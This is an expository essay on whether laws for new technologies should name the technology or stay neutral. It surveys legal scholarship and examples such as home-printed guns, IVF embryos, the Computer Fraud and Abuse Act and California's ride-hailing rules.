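# Technology-Neutral and Technology-Specific Lawmaking for New Technologies

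## When existing law seems to run out, and what the drafting choice is

Technology-neutral and technology-specific lawmaking are two ways of writing legal rules for new technologies. A technology-neutral rule describes conduct or a result, such as making noise at night, and applies no matter what device a person uses. The scope of a technology-specific rule depends on a named or described technology, on the people who use it, or on one way of using it. Lawmakers usually face this choice after a new device appears and someone complains that existing law does not cover it.

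The gun printed at home is one such device. US federal gun law works mainly by controlling sales and transfers. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires a licence from people who make firearms for sale or distribution, but not from people who make them for their own use. For decades this omission hardly mattered, because making a working gun took money and skill, and buying one was easier. Now the owner of a 3D printer can download a file and print a gun. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) uses this case to illustrate a legal gap, which is a situation that no existing rule seems to decide.

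Such gaps are rarer than talk about law "falling behind" suggests. Crootof and Ard point out that the inventor of a wholly new gadget must still obey commercial law when selling it and pay damages after hitting someone with it. The US judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a dispute over a butter churn because there was no law of churns. General rules on property and contract apply to churns, as they do to most inventions.

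### Four problems that follow technological change

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, compared the legal literature on railways, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), genetic testing, computers and the internet. She argues that lawyers regularly complain about new technology because some technologies let people do things they could not do before, but existing rules assume the old limits. An electric can opener saves time and needs no new law, whereas IVF created a new industry and a new thing, the embryo outside the body. She sorts the resulting legal problems into four types.

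A technology can create a need for special rules even when existing law is clear. Nineteenth-century railways, for example, endangered workers and neighbours and concentrated economic power. Special rules may also be needed to encourage a technology. Governments have subsidised railway building and required health insurers to cover IVF.

Uncertainty is a separate problem, in which rules exist but it is unclear how they apply. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos. If the embryos were children, a court would decide custody by the children's best interests; if they were property, the couple owned them jointly. The trial judge held that human life begins at conception and awarded the embryos to the wife. The Court of Appeals ordered joint control. The state's Supreme Court then rejected both descriptions, said that embryos deserved special respect,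 and balanced both parties' interests. IVF also made the word "mother" ambiguous, since one woman can now supply the egg and another give birth.

A rule can also apply clearly and still miss its purpose. It is overinclusive if it covers conduct outside that purpose, and underinclusive if it leaves out conduct within it. Bennett Moses takes the textbook rule "no vehicles in the park" and imagines a silent, clean "bubble car" that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The rule would ban this car for no good reason, but might not cover a noisy, polluting "hover car" that flies above the park. One of her real examples is the old US rule on business records as evidence. Courts admitted a record without its author as a witness only if, among other conditions, it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computer systems constantly update records and discard the original, so printouts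 didn't meet this condition, and many courts changed the rule to admit them.

The last problem is obsolescence, which Bennett Moses traces to three causes:

- The regulated conduct may fade away. The "mailbox rule" of contract law, under which an acceptance counts from the moment of posting, matters little once people exchange written messages instantly.
- The facts that justified a rule may change. A California statute of 1872 presumed, with no possibility of rebuttal, that a child was legitimate if the wife lived with a husband who was not impotent. Blood tests later gave courts a better way to exclude paternity, and in 1980 California let husbands rely on them.
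- Enforcement may become too expensive. Some writers argue that bans on drugs in sport cannot survive drugs that no test detects.

Of these four problems, uncertainty comes closest to a legal gap, but even it may come from too many rules rather than too few. An overinclusive or obsolete rule does decide the case, but people object to the decision. The 1968 Act also gives a fairly clear answer about hobbyists who print guns at home. They need no licence, because the Act requires one only of those who manufacture for sale or distribution. A critic who finds that answer dangerous would do better to argue that the Act is underinclusive or that home-printed guns need a special rule.

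Bennett Moses distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that bear on all drafting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that a word like "vehicle" has a settled core and a doubtful edge, which includes bicycles and roller skates. A careful drafter can shrink that edge by listing what counts. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann observed that however carefully someone frames a sentence, a case may later arise that it does not settle. Unforeseen technology creates this second kind of doubt. No drafter can remove it in advance, so an old statute that fits a new device badly is not necessarily badly written.

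### Whether the law has run out depends on the question

Suppose a country has one set of laws for houses and another for boats, and somebody invents the houseboat. Crootof and Ard take this example from a colleague's class. One lawyer will say that both bodies of law apply and that a court must work out which prevails. Another will say that a floating home is a new kind of thing that neither body of law was written for. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first lawyer is asking which analogy fits better, which assumes that an old rule will apply. The second is asking whether any analogy fits, which opens the way to new legislation.

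People usually choose a legal comparison with a particular outcome in mind. In disputes over people who find work through apps, labour advocates liken them to employees and the industry likens them to independent contractors. Somebody who wants a new statute can say that they resemble neither. A company may likewise benefit commercially from saying that its product fits no existing category, so that no regulator has authority over it.

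Whether an analogy holds also depends on the rule's purpose. Cars and wagons both have four wheels, which may matter to a rule about axles but is irrelevant to a speed limit. In 1916 a federal court in Montana held that a statute allowing the government to seize wagons that carried liquor into prohibited areas did not cover automobiles. Crootof and Ard note that the court could have decided the other way if it had focused on the statute's aim of stopping the liquor.

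Existing law can cover a single device for one purpose but not for another. Crootof and Ard discuss autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets on their own. Existing weapons law offers a workable analogy for deciding how armies may lawfully use these systems. It offers much less help in deciding who is responsible for a malfunction, because the system acts independently and no threat of punishment can deter it. The nearest comparisons are child soldiers and animals used in combat, and international criminal law holds neither individually liable. Crootof has argued that filling this gap requires new law.

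The claim that the law has run out therefore needs testing against a particular rule and a particular question. Much of that test is finding out whether existing law gives no answer or just an unwelcome one.

### The dispute over exceptional technologies

Many such claims rest on the idea that certain technologies are exceptional. In a 1996 conference speech, reprinted in part in Crootof and Ard's *Technology Law* (2025), Judge Frank Easterbrook argued against a separate law for the internet, calling the subject "the law of the horse". Many cases concern people who buy horses or get kicked by them, he said, but a student learns more from general courses on property, torts and commercial transactions. Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999 that studying the internet does offer a general lesson, which is that software design constrains people much as legal rules do. Ryan Calo later defined a technology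 as exceptional when its arrival in the mainstream requires systematic legal change to preserve, or if necessary replace, an existing balance of values. He thought that robots have distinctive qualities of this sort: they act physically on the world, they adapt their behaviour, and people tend to treat them as though they were human. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, quotes Calo's definition and attacks it, reasoning that if a technology's own qualities drove legal change, the same sequence of disruption and reform should occur in every country the technology reaches. She looked at the printing press, cameras, computers, drones and the internet, found far too much variation for that, and concluded that no technology has been exceptional.

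Kaminski (2021), in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene*, rejects Easterbrook's verdict on the field but also does not attribute the disruption to the technology itself. In her account, a feature of a technology upsets the law only because earlier lawmakers and judges built the law in a way that makes the feature matter. She borrows from Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel the term "imagined regulatory scene", meaning the typical situation people have in mind when they frame a principle. Much American free-speech doctrine, for instance, was built around one broadcaster addressing many passive listeners, a situation that online platforms changed. Jones's evidence seems to me to count strongly against the view that a technology has essential qualities that dictate a legal response.

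It is a weaker objection to the modest claim that a technology can strain one country's law badly enough to call for wide reform, which Kaminski's account allows for. Crootof and Ard drop the search for exceptional technologies. They argue in *Technology Law* that every new product raises legal questions, including whether last year's speed limits apply to this year's Honda Civic. Some of these questions go unnoticed because their answers are so obvious.

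### Stretching, creating or reassessing

Once somebody has identified a real problem, Crootof and Ard distinguish three responses: stretch existing law, create new law, or reassess the whole regime.

Stretching existing law means applying an old rule to a new technology by interpretation or analogy. Leenes recounts how the Dutch Supreme Court did this with electricity. The court reasoned that the provision protected an owner's assets, which have some independent existence and which people can control, transfer and accumulate. Electricity shares those properties and has value, so the court held that the provision covered it. The Montana court had declined to make a similar extension from wagons to cars.

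Legal actors overwhelmingly prefer to stretch existing law. Stretching takes less effort than legislating, and judges who disagree about a rule's ultimate purpose can still agree that a new case resembles an old one. But it can go badly wrong, as it did when two naval agreements of the 1930s applied the rules for surface warships to submarines. Those rules required a warship to secure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before disabling the ship. A submarine had no room to take those people aboard and could not safely escort the ship to port. Navies widely ignored the requirement in the Second World War, though it still formally binds the states that accepted it.

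Creating new law is normally a job for legislatures, agencies and treaty negotiators, since most courts have to work with existing rules. Reassessing a regime goes further, because it means asking whether the regime's aims or institutions still make sense. Printing guns and drugs at home could force a reassessment of every system that relies on monitoring their sale. The railways led the US Congress to set up its first independent regulatory agency, because regulating competition between them took expertise and agility that Congress lacked. These responses can also be combined, as when a legislature passes a narrow statute while courts keep extending older law to cover the same technology.

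### The scale from neutral to specific

The drafting choice arises when lawmakers decide to write something new. Crootof and Ard present it as a scale, with four possible rules for a park. A rule could prohibit:

1. using an AK-47;
2. using guns;
3. using weapons;
4. activities that might hurt others.

The ban on AK-47s is the most technology-specific of the four, and someone who brings a different rifle does not break it. The ban on guns covers that rifle but not a crossbow. The ban on weapons covers both, but a judge may have to decide whether a baseball bat is a weapon. The ban on harmful activities mentions no technology and could apply to a reckless cyclist. "Neutral" and "specific" are thus matters of degree. A rule about guns is more neutral than one about AK-47s but more specific than one about weapons. More neutral rules cover more future devices but leave more for someone else to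 interpret.

This scale is easily confused with a separate one, which runs from precise rules to open standards. A precise rule, such as a numerical speed limit, fixes in advance what people must do. An open standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, leaves that judgement to whoever applies it later. The park example might suggest that the two scales always match, because its specific ban, on AK-47s, is precise and its neutral ban, on harmful activities, is open.

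A lawmaker has to decide both how closely to tie a rule to a technology and how precisely to define what the rule requires. These decisions are separate, as two noise laws show. Ossining, New York, has a law that tells users of leaf blowers to "exercise courtesy" and take reasonable steps to limit their impact. The law is technology-specific because it names a machine, but it is also an open standard, and neighbours could disagree about what courtesy requires. An ordinance that forbids noise above 50 decibels between 10 pm and 7 am is technology-neutral, since it applies equally to a leaf blower, a drum kit and a machine that nobody has yet invented. It is also precise, because anyone with a sound meter can check compliance.

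### What "neutral" can mean

Politicians and officials often call for technology-neutral law without saying what they want from it. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, complained that advocates used the term in divergent senses. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, examined it as a policy slogan in the regulation of information and communication technology. Crootof and Ard report four aims that he found behind it:

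- Regulating effects: the law should secure a particular result, as the 50-decibel limit does.
- Functional equivalence: the law should treat different modes of the same activity alike, for instance online and offline.
- Non-discrimination: the law should not favour one technology over another that has similar effects.
- Future-proofing: the law should be flexible enough not to hinder technical development or need frequent revision.

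A rule can meet one of these aims and fail another. Bennett Moses imagines a rule that every road vehicle must stop within a set distance on a wet road. The rule treats existing braking systems equally, because any system that stops the car in time will pass. But a future car that had weak brakes and bounced harmlessly off obstacles would fail, even though it protected life just as well. The rule is therefore non-discriminatory today but not future-proof. Fair treatment can also require a lawmaker to name a technology. Bennett Moses thinks it is arguably right to restrict unsolicited faxes more tightly than unsolicited emails, because their costs differ.

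Reed distinguishes rules that are indifferent to which technology people use from rules that are neutral only about how people implement a given technology. The night-time noise limit is of the first kind. The stopping-distance rule is of the second, since it applies only to road vehicles but lets manufacturers choose the brakes. The term "technology-neutral" could fairly describe both, but a hovering vehicle might fall outside the stopping-distance rule and still be subject to the noise limit.

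Koops concluded that legislation should abstract from concrete technologies far enough to last, but not so far that people lack sufficient certainty about what the law requires of them now.

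## The arguments for and against naming the technology

Lawmakers who follow Koops's advice have to trade a rule's durability against its certainty. Crootof and Ard observe that people commonly assume technology-neutral rules are better because they expect them to go out of date more slowly. Neutral rules often do last longer, but they also have weaknesses, and technology-specific rules have strengths that their critics tend to overlook.

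### What neutral wording offers

A neutral rule, such as the night-time noise limit, can last longer because nobody has to amend it each time a new device appears. Where it is less clear that the rule covers a device, courts, agencies and firms can extend it by analogy. Wide coverage matters especially in international law, because some lawyers hold that a rule binds only the states that have agreed to it. When states began to launch satellites, and later to conduct operations in cyberspace, lawyers asked whether any existing law applied. It is easier to conclude that a rule applies if it is worded broadly.

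But a rule can depend on a technology without naming it. The common law traditionally gave a landowner the airspace above the land "up to the heavens". The doctrine named no technology, but it worked only while nobody could make practical use of the air. US courts set it aside after the aeroplane arrived, and a Minnesota court in 1923 attributed it to "an age of primitive industrial development". US safety rules for commercial trucks similarly depend on trucks having human drivers. They require at least ten hours off the road each day so that the driver can rest, which would needlessly idle a driverless truck.

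Crootof and Ard use the truck rule twice, once as a specific rule that has become overinclusive and once as a neutral rule with a hidden assumption. Both descriptions fit, because the rule covers every make of truck but depends on there being a human driver. How neutral a rule looks therefore depends partly on which later invention one tests it against.

Neutral wording also avoids favouring one product, which leaves room for better designs. If a statute accepts only one kind of electronic signature, firms have little reason to develop another. For civilian drones, Rwanda instead uses performance standards, which set a result and leave the means open. Its regulator can, for example, require a drone to stop within a certain number of seconds and let the manufacturer decide how. But the legal scholar Michael Birnhack, whose work Crootof and Ard draw on, notes that open-ended wording may deter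 developers, who cannot be sure in advance what the law allows.

Legislators may agree more easily on a neutral rule, because they can share a broad aim while disagreeing about how it applies. Many states can accept that weapons should stay under "meaningful human control" partly because they understand the phrase in very different ways. Their disagreement will return when someone has to decide whether a particular weapon complies. Koops warned that neutral wording can become so vague that it means nothing.

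Broad wording is also useful when lawmakers know too little to write anything more precise. They can forbid the obvious harms at once and gather evidence for narrower rules later. Broad wording also helps when a technology has no settled definition. Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley advise lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns" because the word "robot" covers machines that differ widely in design and use.

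But the narrower rules may never follow. Once a broad rule is in force, legislators may believe they have dealt with the problem, or may not want to reopen an old compromise. Crootof and Ard think this can make it harder to fix an overinclusive rule than to write a new one where none exists. Meanwhile, the broad rule may stop useful conduct. Net neutrality laws, for example, forbid internet providers to favour some websites over others. Some jurisdictions have applied them to "zero rating", in which mobile companies waive data charges for sites such as Wikipedia. The practice is open to abuse, but it has also given free access to people who could not afford data.

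### What naming the technology offers

The main advantage of a specific rule is clarity. If a law bans a drug or weapon by name, people know what to avoid. This matters most in criminal law, where a mistake can send someone to prison and US courts require clear wording before they convict. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, also bars judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy. But a chemist may get around a list of banned drugs by making a new compound.

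A specific rule can also fit its subject more closely. Motorcycles, cars and tractors differ in their dangers and emissions, so a regulator will usually do better with separate rules for each than with one set for all motor vehicles. But how well specific rules fit depends on what the lawmaker knows when writing them, and they fit less well as the technology changes.

Narrow wording also limits how a law can later be interpreted. States draft weapons treaties tightly because they do not want future readers to extend a ban to weapons not yet imagined. A legislature may do the same to stop an industry from reinterpreting its duties. But the industry may instead design a product that complies with the text of a regulation while defeating its aim, which Dan Burk calls "perverse innovation."

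Switching to a substitute does no harm if the substitute avoids the original danger, but some substitutes are worse. Charlie Dunlap has argued that the ban on non-lethal chemical weapons in war pushes soldiers towards lawful weapons that do more damage. A rule that covers only certain kinds of users can leave a similar gap. US financial privacy law restricts what "financial institutions" may do with people's information. Data aggregators collect much the same information from web browsing and apps, but they fall outside the definition.

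Paul Ohm, writing about surveillance law, argues for technology-specific rules because they are short-lived. As Crootof and Ard report, he points out that a law about telephones does not govern the internet, so when people move to the new medium, lawmakers who still want a rule must decide again what it should be. Under a neutral rule, the old decision would carry over without anyone reconsidering it. A legislature can also force a review by writing an expiry date into a statute, but it has to guess the date, whereas a technology-specific law loses its effect when the technology changes. A short life also limits the damage if lawmakers acted on poor information.

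Ohm's mechanism works only if the named technology falls out of use and lawmakers then respond, and neither is certain. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was meant to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then involved tapes. Copying moved to computers, and the Act became a dead letter within six years. Bennett Moses sees no real reason to repeal it, but notes that its original goal now needs other legislation.

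A rule that names a technology can also outlast its purpose. As late as 2019, New York's labour law required passenger lifts for public use to have a seat for the operator. The rule still applied because lifts were still in use, even though the operator's job had largely disappeared.

Naming a technology can also lock it in, because people keep using the legally approved product even when a better one exists. Firms therefore have good reason to influence the wording, and a narrow bill may pass with little public notice. In 2013, after intensive lobbying, California created a category called "transportation network companies" for firms such as Uber and Lyft, with fewer obligations than the taxi laws imposed. But lobbying can also block a specific rule. If the costs of a rule fall on one industry, that industry will organise against it, usually without organised opposition from the public that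 would benefit.

### Who decides what the rule covers

The legislature or agency that writes a technology-specific rule largely decides how it applies to a particular machine. Birnhack argues that technology-neutral rules shift power to the courts and the executive, which decide case by case after the technology is in use. Crootof and Ard add prosecutors and regulated firms, since a firm has to interpret the rule before anyone else does.

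Later decision-makers have the advantage of knowing what the technology does, but they may ignore what the legislature wanted. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for what their users post, and courts widely recognise that it exists to promote free speech. Airbnb has nevertheless invoked it against restrictions on short-term property rentals. Courts may also bring back the distinctions that neutral wording left out. Burk and Lemley found that US patent law is neutral in theory but that judges apply it differently to different technologies.

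Lawmakers have reason to prefer a neutral rule if they trust the courts and expect rapid change, and to name the technology if they fear aggressive prosecutors or an inventive industry.

### From ABS brakes to human life

Bennett Moses's rule about stopping distances, which would fail a car that bounced harmlessly off obstacles, is one step in a longer example. Bennett Moses starts with a rule that names a product and rewrites it to serve ever more general goals. Cars should stop quickly in all weathers, so that there are fewer accidents, so that fewer people die on the roads, so that fewer people die at all. In simplified form, her four rules are:

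1. Every vehicle sold must have ABS (anti-lock) brakes.
2. Every road vehicle sold must be able to stop from a speed of *x* within *y* metres on a road under *z* millimetres of water.
3. Tests must show that a road vehicle travelling at speed *x* on that wet road will have no harmful collision with a stationary object that the driver first sees *y* metres away.
4. Everyone must act so as to preserve human life.

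The ABS rule is the easiest to obey and enforce because a manufacturer knows what to fit and an inspector can check that it is there. But the rule excludes any other system that stops a car just as well.

The stopping-distance rule admits those other systems. Enforcing it requires a test track, and lawmakers must choose the test conditions carefully, because a brake that excels on a wet road may do less well elsewhere. A badly chosen test would favour one product without naming it. The rule also excludes cars that protect people by other means. A car with weaker brakes but a radar that warns of hazards earlier would fail, even if it saved as many lives.

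Both the radar car and the bouncing car could pass under the collision rule, but testers would have to judge which collisions are harmful, which is harder than measuring a distance. The rule still misses some vehicles that may need safety standards, though Bennett Moses has to use examples from science fiction, such as the flying cars of *Back to the Future* and the teleportation of *Star Trek*. A more immediate problem is that the rule fits driverless cars badly because it refers to what a driver can see.

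The duty to preserve human life covers every technology but gives almost no guidance. It doesn't establish how to rank life against other goals, such as economic efficiency, and Bennett Moses doubts that it would lead a car maker to design a safer car. As a rule becomes more general, it assumes less about how cars work, so it applies more widely but has less practical force, because it gives makers less guidance on what to build and inspectors less to measure.

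Bennett Moses advises lawmakers to choose the most general goal at which a rule still works in practice. The right level of generality varies by subject. Limits on market power work at a high level of generality and will probably treat unforeseen technologies fairly. In 1927, by contrast, the US Congress wanted to stop radio stations from interfering with one another, and the only known method was to put them on separate frequencies. From the 1940s, engineers developed ways for several transmitters to share a frequency. In Bennett Moses's view, no rule written in 1927 could have been both neutral and effective.

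She concludes that lawmakers should seek neutrality in the legal system as a whole, because no single statute can supply it. A legislature can set a broad aim, such as safe vehicles, and delegate to an agency the power to set stopping distances and revise them when designs change. Judges can interpret rules according to their purpose. Law reform bodies can look for activities that no existing rule addresses, which agencies and courts are less able to do.

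Each of these institutions has limits. An agency with authority over vehicles cannot regulate a teleporter, and two agencies may claim authority over the same device. Judges differ in how far they will depart from a rule's wording. Bennett Moses also relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which US courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so US agencies now have less power to settle doubts about new technology.

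### Dickinson's case for general law

Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), has much less faith in agencies and legislatures, and thinks legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". Dickinson would rely mostly on existing general law, such as contract, property, tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) and a few broad statutes. Taking someone's property by force is the same wrong whether the thief carries a sword or a 3D-printed gun. A website that shows a fake countdown timer is deceiving its customers, and US law already forbids fraud and "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices. Dickinson applies the same reasoning to lawsuits over false statements by chatbots.

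Driverless cars are a harder test because if a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, nobody may be able to find the technical fault that caused it. Dickinson replies that courts have faced this difficulty before and can leave the loss to insurance, hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault, or presume carelessness and let the manufacturer disprove it. When Toyota drivers sued over sudden acceleration, a federal court let the litigation proceed although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a specific software bug. But these options lead to very different results, and a court that chose liability without fault for all such crashes would be making new law.

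Dickinson's favourite historical example is the lift. Early courts declined to treat lifts as a nuisance or as imminently dangerous, and mostly asked whether owners and builders had taken reasonable care. Legislatures then added rules on rope strength, brakes and operators. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating a lift that moved faster than 200 feet per minute. In 1919 New York banned women from working as operators before 7 am, and some women complained that the law was really meant to keep the jobs for men. The operator rules look foolish or self-serving, but Dickinson does not show that the rules on ropes and brakes cost more than they saved.

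Dickinson gives four general reasons why laws aimed at a new technology tend to go wrong. Lawmakers cannot gather the knowledge they need, since much of it concerns local conditions and personal preferences that people discover only when they have to choose. Industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Officials enforce the rules selectively. Finally, US agencies must go through so much analysis and litigation to change a rule that outdated ones survive. This last reason is a direct objection to Bennett Moses's reliance on agencies.

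California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 is the main example of industry influence. Legislators rushed to pass it to head off a ballot initiative, and lobbyists helped soften it. Large companies could also afford compliance more easily than small ones. Dickinson accepts that the Act still gave people meaningful new rights.

Most of these objections apply to any new legislation. A neutral statute faces the same lobbying, and it leaves officials more room for selective enforcement because its words cover more conduct. Dickinson's own model for consumer protection, the Federal Trade Commission Act, dates from 1914 and gives a federal agency very broad powers. The argument therefore supports trying existing law first more strongly than it supports neutral drafting once a legislature has decided to act.

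### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, is Dickinson's chief example of overreach. Congress passed it in 1986, when few people used computers, to punish people who broke into government systems. It forbade people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they had. In 1996 Congress extended it to any "protected computer", which covers practically every computer connected to the internet. The Act came to allow private lawsuits as well as prosecutions.

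Computers then spread through offices, and employers wrote policies on how staff could use them. On a broad reading of the Act, an employee who broke company policy by checking personal email had exceeded authorised access. Companies began to use the anti-hacking law in ordinary business disputes, and prosecutors could bring a charge over almost any misconduct that involved a computer.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a licence-plate database for personal reasons, though his department allowed him to use it only for work. The Court held by six votes to three that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information that is off limits, not by misusing information they are allowed to see. The majority said the government's reading would make criminals of people who embellished an online dating profile. The dissenting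 justices objected that the majority was judging what Congress meant in the 1980s by how people use computers now.

*Van Buren* offers limited support for the view that naming a technology causes overreach. The Act names a technology, computers, but it describes the forbidden conduct in very open-ended terms. A neutral statute against using anyone's property beyond the owner's permission would have reached even further. The Act's history also counts against Ohm's expectation that a specific rule will fade along with its technology, because the Act's reach grew as computers became more common. A court did repair the Act, as Dickinson would hope, but only 35 years after it passed and after decades of disagreement among the lower courts.

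### Waiting for harm or acting before it

Dickinson's advice is close to what Crootof and Ard call the permissive approach, in which lawmakers don't regulate a technology until someone shows that a specific harm is likely and serious enough to justify it. Under a precautionary approach, the burden of proof falls on the people who want to use the technology. A government may ban or suspend it, or demand evidence of safety first, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new drugs. Supporters of precaution disagree about how far to go. The 1992 Rio Declaration says only that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strongest version would ban a technology until its makers have proved it safe.

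Waiting to legislate can prevent wasted effort. In the late 1960s and 1970s, some international lawyers proposed new legal regimes for weather modification, but the expected technologies never arrived. Waiting also lets lawmakers learn from how a technology is used, but by the time they understand it, people may depend on it. Many connected home appliances and voting machines are open to hacking because no rule required better security, and their owners do not want to pay to replace them. Regulators can also learn while taking precautions, for instance by allowing only controlled trials.

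Both sides appeal to the same theory of politics, that a small group with a lot at stake will organise better than a large public whose members each have little to lose. Dickinson infers that industry will capture new rules, while Crootof and Ard infer that it will prevent them, citing leaded petrol. Researchers recognised the health risks by the 1920s, but lobbyists delayed regulation for more than 50 years. Dickinson answers that precaution also has hidden victims. The public blames drug regulators for approving a harmful medicine but rarely notices the patients who suffer while a good one awaits approval.

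General law works best when an injured person can identify who caused the harm and money can make up for it. A car crash usually meets those conditions, but lead in the air does not, because it harms many people slightly and nobody can trace an injury to one seller. The argument for precaution is stronger for harms like these and for harms that cannot be undone.

Courts can also leave a known danger in place even when the victims are easy to identify. Bennett Moses describes how nineteenth-century US judges held that railway workers had accepted the risks of their job and so could not sue their employers. Inventors later produced power brakes and automatic couplers that would have prevented many deaths, but the railways had little incentive to buy them. Of the 94,787 new freight cars in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. The general law had been clear for decades when Congress corrected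 it in 1893 with a statute that named the technology. The statute made the brakes and couplers compulsory and removed the employers' defence where they were missing.

When to act is a separate question from how to word the rule. The requirement to test new drugs is precautionary, but it applies to a drug however a company makes it. Someone who wants early action therefore still has to justify naming the technology. One good reason is that lawmakers may know too little to predict the law's effects. Birnhack argues that a law with possible bad side effects should be narrow, and lawmakers who act early are more likely to write a law that could have them.

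### Five claims to test

The histories of particular laws can support or refute the following claims:

1. Existing general law is usually enough. The claim fails where that law gave no answer, or a clearly harmful one, and courts did not correct it.
2. Neutral rules stay useful for longer than specific ones. They may still fail if they take for granted something about the technology of their day.
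3. Specific rules prompt lawmakers to look again when the technology changes. Evidence against this would be a gap that stays open for years, or a rule that remains in force after its purpose has gone.
4. Naming a technology favours existing products and well-organised industries more than neutral wording does.
5. The wording determines who repairs the law. If Birnhack is right, courts and agencies should do most of the updating under neutral rules, and legislatures should do most of it under specific ones.

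## How lawmakers choose, and the drafting options in between

Official guidance mostly favours neutral wording. The Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997), which set out US policy for the early commercial internet, advised that rules "should neither require nor assume a particular technology". The EU's 2002 Framework Directive told telecoms regulators to take "the utmost account of the desirability of making regulations technologically neutral". The European Commission's Better Regulation toolbox, a handbook for officials who prepare EU laws, encourages rules that specify an outcome and leave the choice of technology open. A 1993 executive order similarly told US agencies to set performance objectives where feasible and let firms decide how to meet them.

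EU telecoms rules allow exceptions to technology neutrality. The preamble to the 2002 directive let governments promote particular services where they could justify it, and gave the example of digital television, which makes better use of the radio spectrum. The 2018 code that replaced the directive requires neutrality only as far as its other objectives permit.

Officials have also meant different things by neutrality. In 1998 the OECD endorsed principles for taxing electronic commerce that called for equal treatment of online and conventional trade, which in Koops's terms is functional equivalence. In the 1997 US framework, neutrality meant non-discrimination and future-proofing. By 2021 the OECD was advising governments to review their rules repeatedly, on the assumption that good wording alone will not keep a rule current. None of this guidance specifies how general a particular rule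 should be, so other pressures often decide.

### Haste, compromise and lobbying

Lawmakers also face time pressure. California's legislature rewrote and passed its 2018 privacy act in about a week, and had to amend it within three months.

The need for compromise can make a law's wording broader or narrower. A broad aim may be easier to agree on than its details, but Bennett Moses points out that when legislators have different goals, a narrow rule about one technology may be all they can agree on. Crootof and Ard note that in treaty negotiations, states that dislike a rule may accept it only if its wording is very broad.

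Lobbying is the best-documented pressure on lawmakers, and California's ride-hailing rules show how it can produce a technology-specific category. In 2012 the state's Public Utilities Commission fined Uber, Lyft and a competitor, SideCar, $20,000 each for carrying passengers without the permits that existing law required. The regulator therefore thought that existing law already applied to them. A year later, after a lobbying campaign, it created a new category, the "transportation network company", for firms that arrange paid trips "using an online-enabled application (app) or platform" to connect passengers with drivers who use their own cars.

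The new companies had to obtain a permit, check drivers' criminal records, have cars inspected and carry $1 million of insurance for each incident. But they were not subject to the limits on fares and vehicle numbers that cities such as San Francisco imposed on taxis. The rules for the same journey therefore depended partly on whether the passenger booked it through an app. Crootof and Ard report that other US states and foreign governments soon copied the category. Some of the difference had a practical basis, since an app can show the fare and record the driver's identity before the trip, which a taxi hailed in the street cannot. That would justify different rules on fares more easily than different limits on the number of cars.

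### Techniques between the extremes

A drafter can also combine neutral and specific wording, or write a specific rule and arrange for someone to update it. In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley advise drafters to "regulate verbs, not nouns", which avoids defining the technology at all. A city worried about delivery robots could forbid anyone to block the pavement, and the rule would also cover abandoned scooters. The advice works less well for licensing or registration, because officials need to know which machines must be licensed or registered. For such cases, they suggest marking out a range within which robots fall, without trying to state what makes something a robot.

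When a law has to name a thing, the drafter can use a functional definition, which describes what the thing does without specifying how it is built. In 1996 the US Congress defined a telecommunications service as the offering of telecommunications to the public for a fee, "regardless of the facilities used". A telephone company could replace copper wire with fibre or radio and still meet the definition.

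Another option is a list that somebody other than the legislature can amend, as in the EU AI Act and Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. The 1971 Act names the drugs it controls and lets ministers add or remove drugs by order if both Houses of Parliament approve. An order takes less time than a new statute, but chemists could still design compounds faster than ministers could list them. In 2016 Parliament therefore added a functional definition, which covers any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it", apart from exempted ones such as alcohol. Sellers can no longer avoid the law by changing a molecule. But it was not always clear what the new definition covered. Before it took effect, ministers had to ask their scientific advisers whether it included "poppers", and the advisers thought it did not.

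Delegated power can also create exceptions. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, but every three years interested parties can ask for exemptions. In 2021, Crootof and Ard counted fourteen classes of works that had received one. They add that many scholars think the process is too flawed to protect the public interest.

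An open-ended list gives examples and also covers similar things. In British statutes, "writing" includes typing, printing, lithography, photography and "other modes of representing or reproducing words in a visible form". Parliament adopted that wording in 1978, and it covers text on a phone screen without amendment, though not a voice message, because the words must be visible. Bennett Moses recommends such lists, and also replacing shorthand with the idea behind it. For example, a drafter who writes "document" may mean any preserved communication, and can say so in a definition. This requires careful wording, but the drafter doesn't have to predict future inventions.

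US road-safety law uses performance standards, defining a safety standard as "a minimum standard for motor vehicle or motor vehicle equipment performance". The statute can stay general because Congress left the figures to an agency. The agency's brake standard includes a test in which a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres, which is very close to the stopping-distance rule that Bennett Moses imagined.

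Lawmakers who expect a rule to become outdated can set a date to review it. Under a review clause in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the Commission must report on the law "by 25 May 2020 and every four years thereafter", and propose amendments if necessary in light of developments in information technology. Lawmakers don't have to adopt any amendments.

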